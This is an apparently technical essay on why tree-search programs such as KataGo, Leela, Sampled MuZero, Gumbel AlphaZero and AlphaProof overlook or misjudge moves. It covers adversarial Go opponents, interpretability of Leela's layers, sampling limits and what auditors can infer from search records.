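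KataGo also played on against the solver, with 500 visits per move. It kept the win in 90.8% of the games that started from perfect-play positions. That is lower than its 98.3% rate for choosing a single correct move with 100 visits, which makes sense because keeping the win requires a series of correct moves.

### Neglected moves and misjudged moves

A search has neglected a strong move if it gave the move too few visits to discover its strength, and has misjudged the move if it gave it plenty of visits but still computed a wrong average value. The usual test is to make the search give the move more visits, which KataGo's analysis settings allow. If the evaluation soon improves, the problem was neglect. If it is still wrong after a long search, the positions that follow the move need to be examined.

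The search can also neglect moves in those positions, as probably happened in Leela's loss to Stockfish. An auditor could call an error a pure misjudgment only after following the line to a position where the search has tried the relevant replies and the network's evaluations are still wrong.

KataGo appears to have difficulty with cyclic groups mainly because it misjudges them. A cyclic group is a set of connected stones that forms a closed loop around some of the opponent's. *Game analysis*, by the AI safety research organisation FAR AI, describes games in which a specially trained opponent captured such groups. In one game, KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move and put its winning chances at 91%. On its next turn the estimate was below 1%, and two turns later it was above 99%. AlphaGo's estimate after Lee Sedol's move 78 was also wrong for several moves, but it did not swing back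 and forth like this.

In some of these positions, KataGo failed to find the correct move even with 1 billion visits. With Wu's value of c and a gap of 0.2, a search of that size tries every root move with a prior above about 0.0006%, so neglect at the root probably doesn't explain the failures. However, FAR AI does not give visit counts for the saving moves, and neglect deeper in the tree could still contribute.

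In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about attempts to defend Go programs, a KataGo developer explains that cyclic groups are rare in self-play, so the network gets too little data to evaluate them well. What it learns about ordinary fights does not carry over. The developer also describes a separate weakness: KataGo gives away two stones, then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. The developer calls this a blind spot of two or three moves in both the policy and value outputs, and says that more search fixes it more easily than it fixes the errors with cyclic groups.

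KataGo's main training run has included positions with cyclic groups since December 2022. By May 2023 this had worked against the original opponent. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a new KataGo network, playing without search, beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games. Newly trained opponents did better. FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* reports that one of them won 27% of its games against the December 2023 network, which used 65,536 visits per move. KataGo's training then added more positions, but another opponent won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, which used the same number of visits.

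Changing the network design has not solved the problem so far. Go programs had mostly used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. FAR AI's *Vision transformer* reports that a program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, remained vulnerable to the original attack. KataGo began switching its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026. Its announcements describe these networks as stronger and more efficient but give no results for cyclic groups.

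## Correct moves that Leela's network finds and then discards

The network computes each prior in many stages, and the search receives only the final value. In some chess positions, the correct move has a high probability at an earlier stage and a low one at the end.

Most of the experiments below use one of Leela's networks, a transformer with 15 layers. It represents each of the 64 squares with 768 numbers, called activations. Each layer updates these numbers with an attention step, which moves information between squares, and then a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. The network computes its policy and value outputs from the last layer's activations.

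### Future moves inside one run of the network

A single run of the network covers only the current position. Even so, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues presented evidence in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) that the network takes specific future moves into account rather than relying only on rules of thumb. They call this learned look-ahead.

The researchers ran the network without its tree search on puzzles from the chess website Lichess. Each puzzle has one winning move and a known best line that includes at least the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. They discarded puzzles that a much weaker Leela network could solve, since those may not require look-ahead, and kept about 22,500 that the stronger network solved.

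Their main method is activation patching. They made a small change to a position, such as removing a piece, that spoils the correct move. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position. They measured the change in the log-odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its prior. In layer 10, patching the square where the follow-up lands lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a prior from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each position, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

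Jenner and colleagues also found one route this information takes. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head has a table of 64 × 64 weights that set how much information each square takes from every other. In head 12 of layer 12, one weight often carries information from the follow-up's square to the first move's square. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights in the table to zero had a much smaller effect.

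Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations. It identified the follow-up move with 92% accuracy.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh half-moves. The probes were less accurate for later moves and could detect the seventh half-move only weakly. The results also depended strongly on the type of position. Head 12 of layer 12 mattered most when the opponent's reply captured on the square where the first move landed, as happens after many sacrifices. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

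The 2024 experiments follow only the best line, while a search compares several, so they are not enough evidence to call this a search. The network could also have learned certain combinations as whole patterns, in which case its activations would contain the follow-up simply because it is part of the pattern. Cruz tested 609 puzzles with an alternative line and found that disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that the network represents more than one candidate line, but it does not show that the network works out where each line leads and compares the results.

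### A policy for every layer

The logit lens shows which answer a network would give if it stopped after a chosen layer. It switches off the contributions of all later layers and passes the chosen layer's activations to the normal output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, revised 2026) adapts the method to Leela's policy output. This version keeps the rescaling steps of the later layers, because the output normally receives activations that have gone through them.

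The lens gives a probability for every legal move at every layer. To check that these probabilities are meaningful, Sandmann and colleagues had the layers play a tournament against each other without search. The ratings rose from 351 Elo for the raw input to 1,082 after layer 10, 1,356 after layer 12 and 1,670 after layer 13 (the second to last, counting from 0). The complete network reached 2,268. The earlier layers' probabilities are therefore meaningful, but those layers play much worse than the full network.

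In one of their positions, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen, which gives check. The lens shows these probabilities for five of Black's moves:

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qxf1+ (forces mate) | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Qxh2+ | 23.8% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Qc8 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
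| Qd7 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Bc8 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.4% |

The winning move leads from the first layer, but four queen captures share 98% of the probability there, so the network is probably just favouring captures. The change at layer 12 is more informative, with the mating capture rising to 88.3% and the losing capture on h2 dropping to 3.3%. Two layers later, the network favours queen retreats to c8 or d7, both of which lose.

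### How the researchers chose the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call such a position a forgotten puzzle. They started from about 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those that met the following conditions:

- The solution is at least three half-moves long.
- A weaker Leela network gives the correct first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply more than 70%.
- The correct first move has the highest probability at some earlier layer but not in the final output.
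- When the preceding moves of the solution are already on the board, the full network gives each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%.

This left 8,648 puzzles. The same basic filters left 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. The ratio of about one to three makes forgetting look more common than it is, because the filters remove easy puzzles. In a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 88.6%. The paper's counts for a later experiment on that set imply that about 450 puzzles were forgotten and about 700 were not solved by any layer.

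The third condition is weak by itself because the correct move can rank first at any of 15 points, the input and the 14 earlier layers. The early layers also favour captures. Of the correct moves in the forgotten set, 77.9% are captures and 76.9% give check, so an early layer can rank the correct move first just because it is a capture. The last condition helps by showing that the full network can play the rest of the solution, but it does not show that the network had computed that continuation before the first move.

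Sandmann and colleagues checked other Leela networks, which differ in size and training, and found the same gap between what some layer solves and what the final output solves. They ran their remaining experiments on only one network.

### Whether the network had calculated the solution

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the 2024 tests on the forgotten puzzles to find out whether look-ahead contributed to these discarded solutions. The results were similar but somewhat weaker. Probes identified the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 85.9% of the puzzles they could use for the patching test, patching the follow-up's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to a random square.

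Removing the same single attention weight in head 12 of layer 12 lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the forgotten puzzles. In the mate in two, it reduced the prior of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. So even the small probability this move had in the final output depended largely on information about the follow-up.

A stricter test looks at the policy after layer 13. Sandmann and colleagues took the 2,068 puzzles in which patching had a clear effect and the correct move was still in first place at that layer. They then cut one or two weights and counted how often the move lost first place:

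| Weights cut | Correct move loses first place |
|---|---|
| The look-ahead weight in layer 12 | 29.9% |
| The head's other 4,095 weights | 9.8% |
| The corresponding look-ahead weights in layers 12 and 13 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other weight in each of those two heads | 7.5% |

The intermediate solution therefore required information about the follow-up in a substantial share of these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds because the information can take other routes through the network. But even the higher rate leaves more than half of the cases unresolved, and in some of those the earlier layers may have favoured the right move only because it was a capture or a check.

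The network often drops the solution very late. The correct move ranks first in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles after layer 13 and in 63.4% after the attention step of the last layer. In that 63.4%, it loses first place in the last feed-forward step.

### Why the last layers prefer safer moves

The discarded moves have a lot in common. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network instead chooses a quiet move. To measure such preferences, Sandmann and colleagues used handwritten terms from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine. These terms put numbers on properties such as the safety of the king or the opponent's threats. For each layer, they computed

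Σ π(m) · (c after the move − c before the move)

where π(m) is the layer's probability for move m and c is one of Stockfish's terms. The sum is the average change in that property if the program picked moves at random according to the layer's policy.

They computed it for 10,000 positions from ordinary games between engines. The early and middle layers lean towards attacking moves. The last layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

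That is only a correlation, so they also changed the preference directly, using a technique called steering. They calculated the direction in the activations that would strengthen the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, then shifted the activations of all 64 squares the opposite way at layer 13, by half their average size. On the general set of puzzles, the share the network solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. It solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Random shifts helped much less.

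They had chosen this setting using the general set, so the forgotten set was a fresh test once they removed the 53 puzzles that appear in both. Steering recovered 71.7% of the remaining 8,595 puzzles.

This is good evidence that the preference for safety contributes to the low priors. It is weaker evidence that the network had already found each recovered solution, because with the same shift the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved. Steering seems to make the network more likely to play aggressive moves in general, and the right move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles.

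Sandmann and colleagues examined this objection. Across 31 of Stockfish's terms, those that best separate captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves tended to work better for steering, but the correlation between this separation and the recovery of forgotten puzzles was only 0.45. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats worked better than this correlation predicts. Steering at layer 2 was nearly as effective as at layer 13. About three quarters of its effect on the log-odds of the correct move appeared only in the last layer, which suggests that it mainly weakened the preference for safe moves that arises late in the network.

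Puzzles are also designed to reward aggressive play. A network that sacrificed more readily might play worse in ordinary games, where most sacrifices fail. Sandmann and colleagues did not test the steered network in full games or identify how the last layer implements the preference.

### What the training search would have taught

The low priors in the forgotten puzzles could come from the self-play loop that penalises unvisited moves. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on each puzzle, using the settings that had produced the network's training data, and compared the search's visit shares, which would have been the training target, with the network's priors.

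These settings make it hard to overlook a move at the root. The search treats an untried root move as a certain win, so in practice it evaluates every root move at least once. Root noise makes up a tenth of each prior. The search stops when further visits barely change the share of visits each root move gets, which took a median of 861 visits on the forgotten puzzles.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
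|---|---|---|
| Average share of visits on the correct move | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Correct move has the most visits | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Correct move has the highest value at the root | 99.5% | over 99.99% |
| Median final prior of the correct move | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Median probability of the correct move after layer 13 | 26.2% | 46.9% |

If one of these positions had come up in self-play, training would therefore have raised the prior of the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues think the positions most likely never came up. On this account, the network learned from other positions that safe moves are usually better and applies that lesson where it is wrong. An auditor can't infer from a low prior that earlier searches tried and rejected the move in the same position, or that they neglected it there.

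The policy after layer 13 is closer to the search's result than the final policy is, as measured by the training loss, in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles but only 7.3% of the solved ones. The last layer usually improves the policy, and the forgotten puzzles are a selection of cases where it makes it worse.

The training search failed to give the correct move the most visits in 49 forgotten puzzles. In most of these, the search tried the correct move, but the value output misjudged the resulting position as losing, so the search soon turned to other moves. Stockfish confirmed that the solution wins in all 49.

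### How much search the engine needs

Sandmann and colleagues also ran Leela with its normal settings for play. They gave it budgets from 1 to 2,048 positions and counted a puzzle as solved if Leela played the correct first move. They then repeated the test with priors from layer 13 instead of the final ones, leaving the value output unchanged.

| Positions searched | Forgotten, final priors | Forgotten, layer 13 priors | Solved, final priors | Solved, layer 13 priors |
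|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.99% |

When the engine searches only one position, it plays the move with the highest prior. The results in the first row therefore follow from how the puzzles were sorted into the two sets, except for those with layer 13.

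A search of 800 positions leaves about 190 forgotten puzzles unsolved with the final priors and about 120 with the layer 13 priors. A modest search corrects most of the network's mistakes because the correct moves usually keep a fairly high prior. With AlphaZero's constants and a roughly level position, a move with the median prior of 15.9% gets its first visit within about 15 simulations, even if untried moves count as losses. In the mate in two, Lc0's default settings raise the prior of the winning capture from 5.8% to about 6.6%, and by a rough calculation the search first visits it after about 15 simulations. A normal search therefore visits most forgotten moves at the root.

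These errors matter more deep in the tree, where positions get few visits. The engine still chose the wrong move in 46.3% of the forgotten puzzles when it searched 8 positions. The experiment started every search from the puzzle itself, so it does not measure how often such errors distort the value of a longer line.

Using the layer 13 priors throughout would not be a clear improvement. At 8 positions, they solve about 1,870 more of the forgotten puzzles and about 330 fewer of the solved ones. But the general set has about 20 solved puzzles for every forgotten one. At that ratio, with the same error rates, the gain and the loss would roughly cancel. (Sandmann and colleagues expect the override to be more visible in models deployed without a tree search, and harder to correct in language models that reason by sampling.)

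### The value output often disagrees with the choice

The network's value output is often more accurate once the correct move has been played. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it gives the player a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy ranks highest. In the mate in two, it puts Black's winning chances at 1.4% before the move, 99.8% after the capture on f1, and at most 0.3% after any other move.

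For the starting position, the value output's average estimates are a 21.6% chance of a win, 42.1% of a draw and 36.3% of a loss. After the correct move, the estimated chance of a win rises to 75.6%. Evaluating the starting position therefore gives an auditor little warning that a solution exists.

Sandmann and colleagues explain the low starting estimate by comparing it with the moves that the policy would play. They took the value after each legal move and weighted it by the move's prior:

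expected value = Σ prior of the move × value after the move

This gives an average winning chance of 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The correct move has an average prior of 16.9% and accounts for 56% of the total. The value output was trained on games that similar programs played, so it should be low when the policy is unlikely to find the only winning move.

The 97.0% figure is also not the accuracy of a test for overlooked moves. Each puzzle has one clearly winning move, which the researchers already knew. They had also kept only puzzles in which the network plays the rest of the solution confidently, so the network should often recognise the position after the first move as good. An auditor usually has a list of legal moves and does not know whether any of them is better than the one the program chose.

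To use the disagreement as a warning, an auditor would need to know its false-alarm rate, which is how often the value output prefers another move when the policy's choice was correct. Sandmann and colleagues do not report this rate. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 positions, 100 contain a forgotten winning move, and the check flags 97 of them. If it also flags 10% of the other 9,900 positions, it raises 990 false alarms, and only about 9% of its warnings are correct. Checking every legal move with the value network, instead of comparing two moves, would create more chances for false alarms due to noise.

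### What an auditor can recover from the activations

In the mate in two, the final priors of the winning capture and the bishop move to c8 are close, at 5.8% and 4.4%, so a search record would show two similarly unlikely moves. The lens shows that the capture had 88.3% at layer 12, while the bishop move never had more than 2.6% before the last layer.

An ordinary search record doesn't show whether the network found a correct move and then discarded it. Even a full tree stores only the final priors, not the activations that produced them. An auditor with the exact network file can recompute those activations. The network's input also includes the seven preceding positions of the game, so a diagram of the current position alone may not reproduce the same priors.

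The lens can show that a move once ranked first and at which layer it lost that place, but not that the network was wrong to drop it. In another of the paper's examples, where the correct move is a knight sacrifice, the later layers were right to demote two bad moves. A queen check that loses the queen had 49.0% at layer 9, and a rook move that also loses had 51.7% at layer 12, before the final output gave the sacrifice 87.6%. Sandmann and colleagues do not report how often moves that lead at an earlier layer turn out to be bad, but the low ratings of those layers suggest that this is common.

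Explaining why the network discarded a particular move takes more work than reading its layers. The steering results support a general preference for safety across thousands of puzzles. For a single move, an auditor could repeat the intervention and see whether the move's prior rises, or cut the look-ahead weight and see whether the prior falls. In the mate in two, the second test shows that the remaining 5.8% depended on the follow-up, but it does not explain why the prior dropped from 88.3% in the last two layers.

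## Searches that sample only some of the possible actions

In chess and Go, the network can list every legal move, so even a move that Leela's last layer demotes keeps its prior in the tree. Other problems have too many possible actions to list, such as setting the force at every joint of a robot or writing the next step of a proof as text. For these problems, the search draws a few candidates at random from the policy network and builds its tree from those alone.

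### Sampled MuZero

Standard MuZero assumes that the search can list all the actions, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) removed that assumption in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* with a version called Sampled MuZero. One of their test tasks is a simulated humanoid with 21 controls. The network chooses among seven settings for each control, so there are 7²¹ (about 5.6 × 10¹⁷) possible actions at every step, of which the search considers 20.

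When MuZero adds a position to its tree, the network returns every action with its prior. Sampled MuZero instead draws K actions, usually from the policy itself, and returns only those. An undrawn action has no visit count, value or stored prior, so someone reading the tree can't tell whether the network gave it a prior of 3% or one in a billion.

If the network gives an action probability p, the chance that K independent draws all miss it is

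(1 − p)^K

| Probability of the action | 20 draws | 50 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

The program would need 299 draws to have a 95% chance of including an action with a probability of 1%. When actions vary continuously, no single action has a positive probability, so p has to be the combined probability of all the actions similar enough to work.

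A longer search does not add omitted moves, because the program fixes the candidates when the position enters the tree. An ordinary PUCT search would reach a move with a prior of 1% after a few hundred simulations, but in Sampled MuZero the same move stays out for the whole search if it isn't drawn at the start. With 20 draws per position, a plan that needs two consecutive moves with 1% priors has about a 3% chance of being available. Hubert and colleagues mention progressive widening, which would add candidates at heavily visited positions, as a possible extension.

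However, each new search makes new draws, so ten separate searches of the same position with 20 draws each would reduce the chance of missing a 1% action from 82% to 13%.

### Priors that come from the sample

The priors in Sampled MuZero's selection rule also mean something different. The program uses

(share of the draws / sampling probability) × policy probability

and rescales the results to add up to one. If it samples from the policy, the last two quantities cancel and the prior is simply the action's share of the draws. Suppose the network gives one action 8% and another 1%, and each comes up once in 20 draws. Both enter the search with a prior of 0.05.

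The correction avoids counting the policy twice, since a likely action is already more likely to be sampled. On the humanoid running task, Hubert and colleagues found the corrected priors much more reliable than the network's raw probabilities, especially with only five draws.

The network also returns the raw probability of each action it draws. If the record keeps these probabilities and the actions are discrete, an auditor can calculate the highest raw probability that any missing action could have. For example, if the raw probabilities of the distinct actions in the sample add up to 0.93, no missing action can have a raw probability above 0.07. This calculation limits only the missing actions' probabilities, not their value.

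In the control tasks, Sampled MuZero evaluates every sampled action at the root before the search begins, so every action listed there has a value estimate and none is unvisited. Actions that were not sampled have no entry.

### What sampling costs in practice

Hubert and colleagues tested the method on 19×19 Go, where they could compare it with a search that lists all 362 actions. They trained versions with 15, 25, 50 and 100 draws, using 400 simulations per move. The version with 50 draws was nearly as strong as the full search. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has 18 actions, two draws were too few but three were nearly enough. Three draws were enough to learn the humanoid running task, and more than ten brought no visible gain. The Go and *Ms. Pac-Man* results come from one training run per setting.

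Sampling does little harm partly because a full search with a limited budget visits only the moves with high priors anyway. With AlphaZero's constants, 400 simulations and a gap of 0.2, a full search leaves every move with a prior under about 0.8% unvisited. With sampling, which moves the search can visit depends partly on chance. If the program draws directly from the policy, 50 draws miss a move with a 2% prior in about 36% of searches, although a full search would visit it after about 64 simulations. The same 50 draws include a move with a 0.1% prior in about 5% of searches. Being drawn once raises that move's prior to 2%, so the search visits it after about 64 simulations instead of 13,000.

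Average playing strength doesn't show how often random sampling excludes the only good move. Hubert and colleagues prove that the visit shares approach those of a full search as the number of draws grows, but convergence is slowest for moves that the network underrates. If a full search would give a move 90% of its visits but the policy gives it a probability of 1%, their formula gives a standard deviation of about 2 for its visit share with 20 draws. Since a share can't exceed 1, the guarantee is useless with so few draws. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 would take about 8,000 draws.

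### Gumbel AlphaZero and its guarantee

Even when a program can list its moves, it may have too few simulations to try them all. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel*, by Danihelka and colleagues at DeepMind, begins with an example in which search does worse than the network alone. The network gives three moves priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their values are 0, 0 and 1. Playing at random according to the priors earns 0.2 on average. A search that tries only the two likeliest moves and plays the better one earns 0.

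Gumbel AlphaZero and its MuZero counterpart choose the root candidates at random instead. For each move a, the program draws a random number g(a) from a Gumbel distribution, a standard bell-like curve with a long right tail, and computes

g(a) + ln π(a)

where π(a) is the prior. It then takes the m moves with the highest totals. This amounts to drawing m moves from the policy without replacement, so the program never wastes a draw on a move it already has. The difference can be large. If one move has a prior of 90% and a hundred others have 0.1% each, 16 independent draws include a given unlikely move 1.6% of the time. Without replacement, the favourite takes only one of the 16 places, and the chance rises to about 15%.

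The program compares these candidates by sequential halving. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, it runs four phases of about 50 simulations each:

| Phase | Candidates | Visits to each in this phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 25 |

After each phase, it drops the half with the lowest scores, where the score is

g(a) + ln π(a) + σ(average value)

and σ is an increasing function. In the Go experiments, σ multiplies the average value by 50 plus the highest visit count. After the first phase, a lead of 0.1 in average value therefore outweighs a prior about 200 times as large.

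These visit counts mean something different from AlphaZero's. A move with three visits was eliminated in the first round, and the last two moves have nearly equal counts regardless of which was better. As *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) explains, the program plays the surviving move rather than drawing one in proportion to the counts. The unvisited moves did not necessarily have the lowest priors, because a favorable random number can put an unlikely move ahead of a likelier one. Reconstructing which moves were searched therefore requires the random numbers as well as the priors.

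The chosen move is guaranteed to be at least as good, on average, as a move drawn from the network's policy. This holds because the move with the highest g(a) + ln π(a) is always among the candidates, and choosing that move would be the same as sampling from the policy. Adding σ to the scores can change the choice only to a move with a higher value.

This result is guaranteed only if the search correctly values the positions that follow its candidates. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which extends the method to continuous actions, lists reliable value estimates and correct backups among its assumptions.

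The guarantee also doesn't mean that the search will examine every move, or even the best one. In the example with three moves, two draws without replacement include the winning move only about 49% of the time. A search that always plays the winning move when it is drawn earns about 0.49 on average, well above the network's 0.2, but it never tries that move in the other 51% of searches. In their Go experiments, Danihelka and colleagues normally use at most 16 candidates, so on an empty 19×19 board the search leaves at least 346 of the 362 actions unvisited at the root, however many simulations it runs.

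### Training targets for moves without visits

Visit counts would be a poor training target for this search because it samples so few actions, as *MiniZero* (2023) points out. Gumbel AlphaZero builds its target from values instead. A visited move keeps the value the search found. An unvisited move gets the position's estimated value under the network's policy, which treats the move as average. The program then adjusts every prior according to these values.

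In the three-move example, suppose the search tries only the two moves worth 0, and the program correctly estimates the position at 0.2. Both visited moves are then below average. With the scaling from the Go experiments, the training target gives more than 99.9% of the probability to the untried third move, while AlphaZero's target would give it zero.

This weakens the self-play loop that lowers the priors of unvisited moves, but does not remove it. When the visited moves turn out better than average, the targets for the unvisited moves still fall. Those targets all fall by the same factor, so the program has no evidence to distinguish an unvisited winning move from the bad ones. In such a record, an unvisited move's value is only an estimate for the whole position, so an auditor should not treat it as a search result.

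The method helps most when each search has very few simulations. Danihelka and colleagues trained programs on 9×9 Go with between 2 and 200 simulations per move, then tested them with 800. MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, MuZero failed with 4 or fewer, and Gumbel MuZero again learned with 2. With 400 simulations on 19×19 Go and chess, the Gumbel versions roughly matched the originals. The programs trained with few simulations could learn because different searches during training try different actions, even though each search ignores almost all the available ones.

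### AlphaProof's search over proof steps

AlphaProof applies a sampled search to mathematics. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry program, together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind published AlphaProof's methodology in *Nature* in November 2025 as *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

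AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A position in the tree is the list of statements left to prove, and an action is a tactic, a short piece of Lean code that transforms them. The network is a language model that samples candidate tactics for a position and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Lean executes each tactic, and the search continues from the resulting position.

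Some tactics split a statement into several parts, such as the two cases of an induction. The proof needs every part, so AlphaProof's search values the position by its hardest part. The search also samples more tactics at positions it keeps returning to, so a tactic that is missing at first can still enter the tree later, unlike in Sampled MuZero.

A search can be unlikely to draw a particular tactic even when the network gives every piece of it a high probability. If a tactic consists of 20 pieces of text, each with a probability of 80%, the whole tactic has a probability of about 1.2%, and 20 draws will all miss it 79% of the time. Different text can have the same mathematical effect, so the search is less likely to miss the idea than the exact wording.

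When a search succeeds, Lean has checked the proof, so the steps that the search did not examine don't matter. A failed search shows only that the program found no proof with those samples and that budget. It does not rule out a proof in the way that alpha-beta search rules out a move by refuting it. Human contestants found proofs for the two Olympiad problems that the programs left unsolved. AlphaProof can establish that a statement is false by proving its negation, but failing to prove the statement does not establish this.

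When a problem is hard, AlphaProof can also train on many variations of it before searching again. This changes the network's probabilities, so steps that were too unlikely to appear in the first samples may appear in later ones.

### What reinforcement learning can reach in reasoning models

Sandmann and colleagues extend the point about sampling to reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. Developers train many of them on problems with checkable answers. For each problem, the model samples several complete chains, and training makes the chains that reach the right answer more likely and the others less likely.

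Sandmann and colleagues compare training a language model on sampled chains with self-play, where a network is also trained to produce what its own search found. They argue that in both cases the network can learn only from what its prior lets the search find. A language model gives every possible chain some probability, but only the sampled ones can affect training. If all the sampled chains for a problem fail, they receive the same reward and there is nothing to reinforce. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that this is why the method had to wait until language models were good enough to succeed occasionally.

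According to the paper, one important difference is that Leela's search passes values back through its tree, which lets it overcome the prior on the forgotten puzzles. Independent chains can't do this, so they find a correct answer only as often as the model's probabilities allow. The paper concludes that training a reasoning model would rarely correct a bias like Leela's preference for safe moves. This is an argument by analogy, and the paper includes no experiments on language models.

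How rare the correction would be depends on how many unlikely steps a solution needs. The correct move in a forgotten puzzle has a median prior of 15.9%, and 16 independent samples would miss a single choice of that probability only about 6% of the time. A solution that needs five such choices in a row has a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so 16 chains will almost always miss it. A tree search could make progress by finding that the position after the second choice looks better than expected.

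The limit also changes during training. If each chain has a 0.1% chance of being correct, all 16 are wrong 98.4% of the time. But among 10,000 problems of that difficulty, about 160 would have at least one correct chain. If the model learns something general from those, its success rate on the others rises.

Experiments on this question usually measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem with success rate p, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the complement of the formula for missed actions. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after training. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models solved more when both had many attempts. This suggests that the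 training mostly increased the frequency of solutions the model could already sample, and made some others rarer.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) found larger gains in *ProRL* when they trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. On some of these tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed in every attempt. The improvement was greatest where the original was weak. Extra attempts helped the trained model little on some tasks that the original already did well.

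These results refute the claim that training can't extend what a model solves in practice, but they are compatible with Sandmann and colleagues' narrower argument. A model with a success rate of 0.5% fails 256 times in a row about 28% of the time, so 256 failures don't show that the model could never produce the correct chain. A long training run samples far more chains than a test does, and the model can also combine skills it learned on easier problems.

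Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, used artificial problems to control what the model had seen before. Reinforcement learning extended the model's abilities when the problems were somewhat harder than those it had mastered but not entirely beyond it. The argument predicts this result if the prior has to succeed sometimes before training can improve it.

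### Where the comparison with a search tree ends

If 60 of 100 independently sampled chains choose the same approach, that fraction estimates how likely the model is to choose it. This isn't equivalent to a visit count in a tree search, which also depends on the values that earlier visits returned.

A chain of thought also usually lacks a value for each option. The model may write that an approach looks unpromising, but it generates that sentence as text and does not compute it by averaging over positions it examined. AlphaProof also uses a language model, but it records visits and values because it places the model's suggestions in a tree.

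An option's absence from the text is weaker evidence still. An unvisited move in Leela's tree received no simulations, whatever the network computed when it assigned the prior. A language model also computes a lot before it writes each word, and it may have represented an option and rejected it without mentioning it. The forgotten puzzles show that a chess network can do something similar within a single run. Someone with access to the model can compute the probability of a continuation it didn't write, which is the closest counterpart to an unvisited move's prior, but that probability doesn't show whether the model considered the option and rejected it.

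## Asking a search why it did not choose another move

When a program plays an unexpected move, people often want to know why it did not play the one they had in mind. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton: "Every *why* question thus has an implicit *rather than* built into it". The paper answers such questions by supposing that the alternative had happened and looking for a bad result that the actual choice avoided. For example, if a vehicle took road A and another route would have taken longer, the explanation is that the vehicle took road A to save time.

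That conclusion is justified only if the vehicle's planner had estimated the time for the other route. Measuring that route afterwards can show that road A was faster, but it does not explain the choice if the planner never compared the two. Explanations of tree searches have the same problem when the alternative move received few or no visits.

### Explanations drawn from a finished search

Most programs that explain Monte Carlo tree search deal with small planning problems and searches without a policy network. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) explains a search that assigns passengers to the vehicles of a transport service. The search has at most one possible action per vehicle.

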